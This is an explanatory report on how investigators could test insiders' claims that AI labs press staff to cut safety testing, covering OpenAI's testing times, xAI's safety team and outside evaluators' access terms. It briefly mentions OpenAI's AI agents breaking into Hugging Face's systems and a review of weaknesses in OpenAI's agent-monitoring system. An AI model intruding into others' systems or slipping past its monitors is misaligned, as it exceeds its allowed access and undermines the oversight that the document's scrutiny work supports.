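# How investigators test claims that AI labs press staff to put safety second

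## What is alleged at AI labs and who investigates it

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities before launch, build filters and other safeguards, and look for ways to keep models under human control. This work takes time, people and computing power that the company could use for its next product. Current and former staff, usually anonymously, say that managers put the product first by shortening tests to meet launch dates, understaffing safety teams, or punishing those who object. The companies tend to either deny this or accept the facts but explain them differently.

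Few inquiries into such claims at AI labs are public, so much of the evidence on how to run one comes from aviation, nuclear power, oil refining and factory inspection, where investigators have dealt with the same kind of complaint for decades. A former OpenAI safety employee has urged the labs to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

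### Terms

*Internal pressure* is anything managers do, or let happen, that makes staff expect to be worse off for putting safety work ahead of speed or revenue. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk told xAI staff in February 2026 that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". A tester who wanted two more weeks of testing could have heard that as a warning. Whether anyone did is a separate question, and a speech alone is weak evidence of pressure.

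*Safety priority* means what an organisation gives up for safety when safety conflicts with speed or revenue, not what it says about safety. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up a launch by holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the company cited this decision in a statement of 18 November 2026.

An *anonymous report* is one whose author is unknown even to the person who receives it, such as an unsigned message on a lab's hotline about a shortened test. The recipient of a *confidential report* knows who the author is and promises not to reveal the name. The former xAI employee who spoke to Field (2026) for the Verge article *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* made a confidential report, since he asked the reporter to withhold his name for fear of retaliation (punishment for raising a concern or helping an inquiry). Newspapers call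 both kinds of source "anonymous", but most of the insiders they describe this way are probably confidential sources.

*Corroboration* is support for a claim from evidence independent of the original source. In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. *Anonymous Sources*, a catalogue by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, corroborated their account. A *chilling effect* occurs when staff keep silent because they have seen or expect punishment for speaking. A second former xAI employee described one to Field: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

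### The allegations

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises people inside AI companies who are thinking of raising a concern. It tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety.

Some of the 16 entries in AIWI's list directly concern internal pressure. In the OpenAI testing case, insiders said that testers had once found dangerous abilities only two months into a six-month window, which would make a window of days seem very short. They also said that the tests covered earlier versions of models, not the released ones. More than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI told the Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children. They said the safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. The stalled finances of the Stargate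 data-centre project, a Pentagon contract for xAI and OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics are also on the list. These may matter a good deal, but they don't show whether managers rushed testers.

According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, the group searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It narrowed these to cases about AI safety risks and concerns about frontier AI companies, and has so far published 22, consisting of the 16 anonymous cases and six in which the whistleblower gave a name. It used only public material and did not contact the companies, so an entry includes the company's side only where the press or a public document had already recorded it.

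A collection built this way can show what kinds of things insiders allege, but it cannot give a rate. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of staff who worked on safety or the number who raised a concern, and nobody outside the companies has either figure. The numerator is also incomplete, because a case enters the catalogue only after an insider has found a journalist and the journalist has published. Concerns that managers resolved quietly are missing, and so are those that people were too frightened to voice. Each case counts once, whether it rests on a single source or more than 30 people. AIWI observes that the same organisations recur, and it attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, although the entries it lists come to seven and six. That could reflect worse conduct at those two companies, closer press attention, or staff who are more willing to talk.

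The xAI allegations of February 2026 show how a company can dispute what events mean without denying them. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two of the company's co-founders left that month, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. But Field's first source said that the company had let its safety team go and that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Her second source said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that engineers pushed their work straight into the live product, for a long time without human review.

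After the blogger thezvi posted some of these quotations in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk answered on X. He wrote in effect that xAI has no safety team "because everyone's job is safety", and that a safety department would be a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams either and make the safest car and the safest rocket. thezvi replied that both companies do employ dedicated safety staff, and that a task can be everybody's job and still need a team. Both sides therefore seem to agree that xAI has no safety department. They still disagree about whether anyone there did the work, and Musk did not address the specific claim that human review was missing. That is the claim an investigator could test, since each change to a live product normally leaves a log of who approved it.

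Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*, on the website Futurism, and an article in The Decoder ran the same quotations, so the three articles rely on only two sources. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a separate claim by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. He alleges in a California lawsuit that he complained repeatedly to supervisors about safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present the issue to its leadership. Kim has put his name to the claim, so xAI's lawyers can question him about it.

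The largest recent report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared on the news site Axios on 24 November 2026. It draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the article is about the models. It reports that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased systems can be released safely, and that some want training of new ones to stop. A short part concerns internal pressure. It reports that researchers and employees fear executives will choose profits over safety, and that several feel executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Mills does not say how many of the sources hold either view.

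An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply directly addresses the concern about profits, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that executives had not responded to it. That concern would be hard to answer because the employees feared decisions that executives had yet to make, which no record can confirm or refute. An inquiry could check the delayed training and the withheld model, since both are past events.

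Some lab leaders also appear to share their staff's worries. Infobae reported that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for regulating the pace of AI development. Meanwhile, the original claim has grown stronger in retelling. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* says that staff "accuse management" of putting the technology race above safety, whereas Axios had reported a fear of what executives will do. An investigator who starts from the later version may be testing a claim that the sources never made.

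### Who investigates

Seven kinds of body investigate claims like these. How much the public learns depends largely on whom the investigating body answers to.

| Investigator | Answers to | Usually publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Their editors, and the courts if someone sues for libel | Articles that withhold sources' names and carry the company's reply |
| Company lawyers, in-house or from an outside firm | The company, as their client | Nothing, or a summary that the company chooses to release |
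| Board committees | The full board and, through it, the owners | A statement of conclusions, seldom the evidence |
| Outside evaluators | Their own boards and funders, within terms agreed with the company | Reports on models or incidents, often after the company has asked for redactions |
| Regulators | The government, under the statute that created them | Orders, fines and settlements; little while an inquiry is open |
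| Legislatures | Voters | Letters, hearing transcripts and committee reports |
| Courts | The law and the higher courts | Complaints, rulings and exhibits, except what a judge seals |

Several of these investigators often take up the same claim. In August 2025 Reuters published the contents of a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. According to AIWI, Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, opened inquiries. AIWI's catalogue also lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a result of the Washington Post's story. The raid came days after the story, but the timing alone cannot establish that the story caused it.

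Legislators publish more of their correspondence with companies than most investigators do. Blumenthal (2025), the senior Democrat on a Senate investigations subcommittee, wrote to xAI in an inquiry into Musk's conflicts of interest. He attached the replies of Musk's companies and asked xAI to confirm that it would preserve its records. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that senators demanded information from OpenAI in September 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees" (quoted in IBTimes UK).

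None of the seven is well placed to establish whether managers pressed staff to put safety second. Journalists can hear from staff but cannot see the company's files. Company lawyers and board committees can see the files, but they answer to the company they are investigating. Outside evaluators mostly test models, and among them only an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, is likely to see how managers treat people. Regulators and courts can compel evidence where the law allows, but generally only when a breach of the law is suspected, and rushing a test may not be illegal.

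### Why an anonymous claim is hard to check

Later investigators have trouble questioning a journalist's confidential sources, who are effectively anonymous to them. For example, one of the two former xAI employees said there was "zero safety whatsoever," while the other said that basic filters remained, such as those against sexual images of children. The first man may have been exaggerating, or he may not have counted filters as safety. A few follow-up questions would settle it, but an investigator can't ask them unless the journalist agrees to pass them on.

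The details that would prove a claim often identify the person making it. If xAI's safety organisation really had two or three people, an exact account of its meeting with a manager has only two or three possible sources. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which the company dissolved in February 2026, had seven people. Employers can also search for the source. A single source told The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had fed it news articles to find out which employees could have seen the leaked material. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* concludes that anonymity can be narrowed and sometimes reversed. A careful source therefore leaves out dates, names and exact wording, which makes the claim safe to make but nearly impossible to verify.

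The company also holds the records that investigators need. In July 2025, critics said that xAI had released its model Grok 4 without safety testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied this and said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could neither confirm nor refute his denial.

Claims are easier to test when there is evidence outside the company or a document to support them. Companies report sexual images of children to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so the allegation that xAI filed no reports in 2024 can be checked without relying on xAI's own files. Reuters had the Meta document, so Meta could hardly deny it. Claims about pressure seldom come with either kind of evidence. For example, when a manager says in a corridor that the launch date will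 not move, there is no written record.

### The order of work

Because of these difficulties, inquiries usually follow similar steps. The steps overlap in practice, but their order matters because an early mistake, such as asking a vague question or exposing a source, is hard to repair later.

1. The investigator turns the allegation into questions about particular acts and dates, and sets the standard of proof. A claim counts as substantiated only if it meets the standard that the inquiry set in advance.
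2. Investigator and company agree on access, on who pays, and on who decides what the published report leaves out. The company undertakes to preserve its records before it learns which ones matter.
3. The inquiry opens a channel for anonymous and confidential reports, and tests each report for what its author could have seen first-hand.
4. Interviews follow, in every office that worked on the product. The investigator chooses people from a sampling frame, meaning the full list of those who could be asked, because volunteers may be unusually angry or unusually loyal.
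5. Unions and staff groups can add complaints that individuals would not bring alone, and a survey can estimate how common an experience is.
6. The investigator compares the testimony with test logs, launch calendars, budgets and messages. Requests for records cover broad classes of document, since a request for one particular email may tell the company who talked.
7. Claims of retaliation get a separate examination, because the company will usually have a stated reason for a dismissal and the investigator has to judge whether it is a pretext, a reason that hides the real one. Kim's lawsuit turns on this kind of question, as do disputed dismissals at OpenAI in 2026.
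8. The company and any managers whom the draft criticises get a chance to answer. The investigator then weighs what conflicts, words each finding no more strongly than the evidence allows, and publishes.

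## Turning an anonymous claim into questions evidence can answer

The claim "Management is rushing the safety tests" may well be true, but investigators can't settle it in that form with logs or witnesses. Two people can agree about everything that happened at a lab and still disagree about whether it counts as rushing. So investigators first break the claim into smaller claims about whether specific things happened.

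### Splitting the claim

Each smaller claim should specify who made what decision and when, which safety step it affected, and any rule or promise it broke. In an invented example, "they cut the testing" might become "in early March the head of product brought the launch forward by ten days, and the testers then dropped their second round of biological-weapons tests, which the company's safety policy requires". Few sources can supply all of this, but the investigator can ask about whatever is missing.

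Sources often find it hardest to say which promise the company broke. A former OpenAI employee wrote to the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures there were "very siloed", adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". An investigator does better to take the promises from the company's published policies and ask the source only about what people did. Some claims will involve no broken rule, since a manager can pressure staff without breaking one.

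Dates matter because, as time passes, documents become harder to find and people forget the circumstances. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, advises workers in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* to be specific and to report soon after the event.

Next, the investigator marks whether the source saw, heard or inferred each part of the claim. Suppose a tester saw on the team calendar that testing would end on Friday. If a colleague told her that the chief executive had insisted on Friday, she heard that part, and the colleague is the person to interview. If she concluded that the company was afraid of a rival's launch, she inferred it. She may be right about all three, but she has firsthand knowledge only of the date.

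Finally, the investigator writes down what records should exist if the claim is true and what should exist if it is false. They do this before opening any records, because almost anything can look like support afterwards. A launch date that was moved up fits a story of pressure, but it also fits ordinary replanning. Useful evidence would turn up in one case but not the other, such as a planned test with no results. A missing record counts only if somebody would normally have made one.

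### Five forms of pressure

Staff use "pressure" to mean quite different things. The table lists five forms, the traces each might leave, and the innocent explanations an investigator has to rule out.

| Form of pressure | Possible traces | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to skip, shorten or soften a safety step | A message or meeting note; a planned test with no result; several people who separately recall the order | The test duplicated another one, or its tools were broken |
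| Shortened schedule | A launch date that managers fixed before testers estimated their work; refused requests for more time; tests unfinished at launch | Better tools, or a small update to a model that testers already knew well |
| Withheld resources | Refused requests for staff or computing power; posts left empty | A shortage that hit product teams just as hard, or a lack of qualified applicants |
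| Interference with sign-off | A new approver just before the decision; a risk rating that changed without new results; an approval dated before the tests ended | The usual approver was on leave, or the first rating contained a mistake |
| Penalties for objecting | A bad review, transfer or dismissal soon after an objection | Poor performance that managers had recorded before the objection, or a reorganisation that also moved people who had kept quiet |

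Investigators can check most of the innocent explanations by comparison. A safety team's three-week wait for computing power is poor evidence of pressure if the product teams waited just as long, but much better evidence if they waited a day.

Staff can also be under pressure without anyone giving an order. The NRC mentions supervisors who make reporting problems complicated, and incentive schemes that encourage people to report fewer of them. It warns that such cases can be hard to evaluate because they are subtle. The equivalent at an AI lab might be a bonus that depends on meeting a launch date. A tester could feel that pressure even if no manager ever mentioned it, but the terms of the bonus would be in writing.

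One source may allege several of these forms at once. Each is worth checking separately, because a source who saw the schedule shrink may only be guessing that a colleague lost his job for complaining about it.

### OpenAI's testing times

The Financial Times report of April 2025 on OpenAI's safety testing is a good case to work through because the company answered it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* both summarised the report. Neither names a manager who set the dates, so the actor is missing from the start. What remains splits into four claims:

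1. Testers had days to evaluate the new model o3, sometimes less than a week, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months.
2. The tests became less thorough, and testers had fewer resources.
3. OpenAI had promised to test for specialised misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but did so only on older and weaker models. These tests involve fine-tuning, which means giving the model extra training on specialised data to find out how dangerous a determined person could make it.
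4. Some tests used checkpoints, which are versions saved before training was finished, and not the model that the public received.

Another claim was about the company's motive. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a tester as saying "they want it out faster". Unless a manager told the tester this, it is an inference.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no common standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

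This reply mostly explains the shorter testing window rather than denying it. More proof that testers had only days would add little, because a lab would finish sooner whether it dropped half its tests or automated them. The investigator needs evidence that would show which of the two happened.

| What to find out | If OpenAI dropped tests | If OpenAI made tests faster |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests each model went through | o3's list lacks some that GPT-4 had, with no substitute | Every earlier test, or a substitute for it, is on o3's list |
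| What replaced the experts' hours | Nothing, or automated tests of easier things | Automated tests of the same dangers |
| Whether anyone compared the two methods | Nobody did | Staff ran both on one model and got similar results |
| When the window shrank | Before the automated tools were ready | After they were ready |
| What was unfinished at launch | Tests that the plan required | Nothing that the plan required |

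To answer some of these questions, investigators have to reconstruct the test schedule from logs. The timing of the tools seems to me the most informative item in principle, but it isn't enough on its own, because a company can build good tools and still drop tests.

Automated tests are good at repeating questions that somebody has already thought of, so even a full match between the two lists would not show that a lab could find new dangers. According to the insiders, GPT-4's testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. If they found them because they had time to explore, a lab could run every old test in a week and still miss new dangerous abilities. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), a copy of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI said it had not abandoned human-led testing altogether, but an investigator would want to know how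 much of it was left.

Public documents settle part of the fourth claim. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report published with the two models in April 2025, records that METR worked on earlier checkpoints for 15 days and that outside assessors received the final launch candidates as well as early versions. So the insiders were right that some tests used earlier versions, but outsiders could test later ones too. Early access can also be useful. OpenAI has described giving testers early checkpoints, and versions with fewer safeguards, so that they could probe a model's underlying abilities. Running the same questions on a checkpoint and the released model is an easy way to test whether the two were "nearly identical".

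On the first claim, METR's evidence supports the idea that testing time was short, but not that it had recently become shorter. METR said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, and it had received a checkpoint of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, only a week before release. But according to a correction in *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a rewritten news report, METR did not mean that it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

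The fine-tuning claim is the best one to pursue, although it got less attention than the claims about testing time. Investigators can start from a promise OpenAI made, a specific kind of test and a published document. The Decoder found that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o, on one biological task, and none for newer models. Staff may have run such tests without publishing the results. OpenAI has pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning, but that doesn't show whether it kept its own promise. Investigators could request all fine-tuning results on o1, o3-mini and o3, which would come close to settling the matter.

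An older dispute complicates the comparison with GPT-4. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recalled insiders' claims that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One insider said, "We basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied at the time that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the Post was right, testing at OpenAI had already shrunk to days almost a year before o3, so the change the 2025 sources described had begun by then.

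The two reports corroborate each other only if their sources were independent, which outsiders cannot check. The party booking and the safety sign-off both have dates, but companies often book rooms in advance. It would matter more whether the safety team could still have delayed the launch after the booking, and whether anyone tried.

### Testimony and forecasts

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). This doesn't confirm that Anthropic puts safety second, because Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He was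 worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Coxon's only claim about events is that he saw no compromise of safety. The rest is his judgement about the companies' priorities and a forecast. He feared that a company in a race would "skip steps in the oversight process". An investigator could test this by listing Anthropic's oversight steps now and checking after each launch whether staff had completed them.

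How much weight his testimony deserves depends partly on how long he was at Anthropic. Fortune's headline said he spent three years "at the lab", but the Associated Press text beneath it said the three years covered both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that he spent four months at Anthropic. The last two accounts are consistent, so the headline is almost certainly wrong. In four months, a researcher who took no part in release decisions might have seen little of them, so his statement is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favour. An interviewer should ask him the same question about OpenAI, where he apparently spent most of the three years.

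Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets out what staff do between receiving a claim and investigating it. It defines an allegation as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". Staff accept every concern that meets this definition, however minor, and take no information off the record. Whoever receives an allegation writes it down and should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days. The coordinator files it under a number so that the file name does not identify the source.

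Unless the danger is urgent, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally do not test a claim or discuss it with the company until a review board has met, normally within 30 days. The board has at least three members, and an investigator and a lawyer should attend if the claim involves deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation. Members assess how much each concern matters for safety, decide how to check it and record their reasons. If a claim of wrongdoing is too vague, the board first sends staff back to the source for details. Staff cannot do this when a report is truly anonymous, which is one reason the NRC prefers to have a name, although it promises the same type of review without one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* explains that the NRC also wants to be sure it has understood an allegation before it sends inspectors.

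The board can then send the NRC's own inspectors or ask the company to investigate and report back. NRC policy favours asking the company when possible and appropriate, because the company is responsible for safety and has the staff, equipment and documents. But the request alerts the company to the complaint, and the details it needs for a proper review may reveal the source. The NRC leaves out the source's name and, if it knows who the source is, tries to warn them beforehand so that they can object.

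Unless the danger is urgent, the board generally will not ask the company in four situations:

- The necessary details would expose the source, who has not accepted that risk.
- The company could use what it learns to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers or the people who would receive the request.
- Another government agency supplied the information and objects to sharing it.

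When the NRC does ask, it expects the company to show that its reviewers were independent and to justify its choice of interviewees, questions and samples. NRC staff then verify part of the answer, for instance by confirming that the documents it cites exist. They may conclude that the alleged facts were true but involved no safety problem or rule violation. An inquiry at OpenAI could end the same way if it found that testers had only days but that this had not made any test worse. The NRC aims to finish within six months when a concern is not complex and involves neither wrongdoing nor retaliation, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*.

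At an AI lab, a claim of internal pressure is by definition about managers, and often only a tiny team could have made it. Many such claims would therefore be unsuitable for referral to the company under the NRC's criteria. A board committee that forwards an unsigned complaint to the executive whose launch it concerns makes the mistake the criteria are meant to prevent. Outside investigators may have to question the company, since they usually cannot inspect it without its consent. They can reduce the risk of exposing the source by asking about every launch in the past two years.

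## Getting access and keeping the inquiry independent

Most of the answers to an investigator's questions are inside the company. The company may agree to give the investigator access, or a law may force it to disclose information. Agreement is usually quicker and can give deeper access, but the company negotiates the terms. Legal demands are harder to refuse, but they seldom cover pressure that breaks no law.

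### What each investigator can demand

Journalists can demand nothing. The other routes differ most in whether they reach staff as well as documents.

| Route | Documents | Staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the company | Whatever the contract lists | Whoever the contract allows | The company can narrow the terms or decline to renew |
| Legal review that the company commissions | Nearly everything | Nearly everyone, since an employer can order staff to attend | The company controls the results |
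| European Commission request under the EU AI Act | Model documentation and other information needed to check compliance | No express right to interviews | The company or its lawyers write the answers |
| Demand from a US regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission | Files and written answers relevant to a suspected breach | Testimony under oath | The company can fight the demand in court |
| Congressional subpoena | Files relevant to the committee's inquiry | Testimony, often in public | Enforcement is slow and depends on politics |
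| Lawsuit | Files relevant to the claims | Sworn questioning before trial, usually with the company's lawyers present | It can take years, and a judge may seal the evidence |

When a company hires a law firm to investigate, the firm often sees more evidence than any other investigator and makes less of it public. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), legal privilege has generally protected what employees tell their employer's lawyers in such an investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, which can keep an employee's account secret or give it to a prosecutor without asking the employee.

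OpenAI commissioned a review of this kind from the law firm WilmerHale after its board briefly removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI said the firm had held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It also said the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, but readers of the summary had no way to check this finding.

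The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers to get information from providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 lets it require the technical documentation that providers must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. A provider that refuses or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

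Neither article mentions interviews with staff. The Commission could ask a company when it ran its biological-weapons tests and why it shortened them, but the company would choose who drafted the reply. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets the Commission interview anyone who consents. An audit law such as the one in Illinois also needs checking for a right to interview staff, because an auditor with a right to documents may have no right to question employees.

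The White House accord of September 2026 gives investigators even less to rely on. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page document, which includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters report in The Indian Express, notes that the accord did not set out how the reviews should work. The accord is also voluntary, so an evaluator could not use it to make a company produce a witness.

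A court case might give investigators access to a lab's managers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and fast model development ahead of "safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anonymous staff have been making a similar claim. California's claim is still an allegation, but if the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state could question managers under oath about particular launches.

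### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced the most generous agreement so far, with METR, in October 2026. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether models do what their makers intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

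Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. The word "practices" could be important for an inquiry into pressure on staff, since it seems broad enough to cover how managers decide that a model is ready.

METR cannot see customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could be serious. If a researcher complains that a manager cut her tests short and Anthropic's lawyers investigate, their file is likely to be privileged, so METR might never read it, even while working in the same office as the people involved.

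Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is probably right about an audit of the whole company. Six people could still do a good inquiry into one launch if that were their job, but so far it has not been. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes reviews of Anthropic's models, monitoring systems and risk reports, but none about how managers treat safety staff.

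Anthropic's two lower tiers are much weaker:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.

A first-tier evaluator who found signs of a rushed test would need the company's permission to report them. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

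The terms were still changing shortly before the announcement. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. If the sources are right, investigators have good reason to negotiate the first draft of a contract.

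### OpenAI's terms

METR had far less time at OpenAI. In August 2026 it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published their investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, which grew to six days over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. An investigator with less technical knowledge might not have noticed them.

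There was also too much to read. The researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote on X. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this as a reason to doubt how complete the study was. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

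OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls, an influence that did not depend on OpenAI asking for anything.

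A separate pilot had tighter rules on publication. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each nonprofit looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose any redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. Without that disclosure, readers cannot tell whether the summary is short because the researchers found few problems.

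OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger programme on 16 November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

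Some of Transluce's other terms are worth copying. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it could check whether redactions protected trade secrets or executives.

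The programme has a more basic limitation for an inquiry into pressure on staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo, for example, will study whether models covertly work against their developers, which it could do well without learning who set a launch date.

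### Whether staff can speak privately

Neither company's published terms guarantee private interviews with staff. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow them. Under the reported terms, staff may share information and Anthropic encourages them to do so, which is useful, but an employee could still wonder whether her manager will hear about the conversation. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion to prevent leaks included having lab employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and an interview with an observer in the room would not be private.

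Apollo's terms at OpenAI are the most restrictive on access to staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so an unlisted employee can't report a manager to Apollo without the company knowing first.

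Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That is reasonable for technical claims, since staff misremember details and a log can settle the matter. But if a tester says that her manager told her to stop looking for problems, there may be no log, and OpenAI would have to attest to evidence against itself. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can at least report that it declined.

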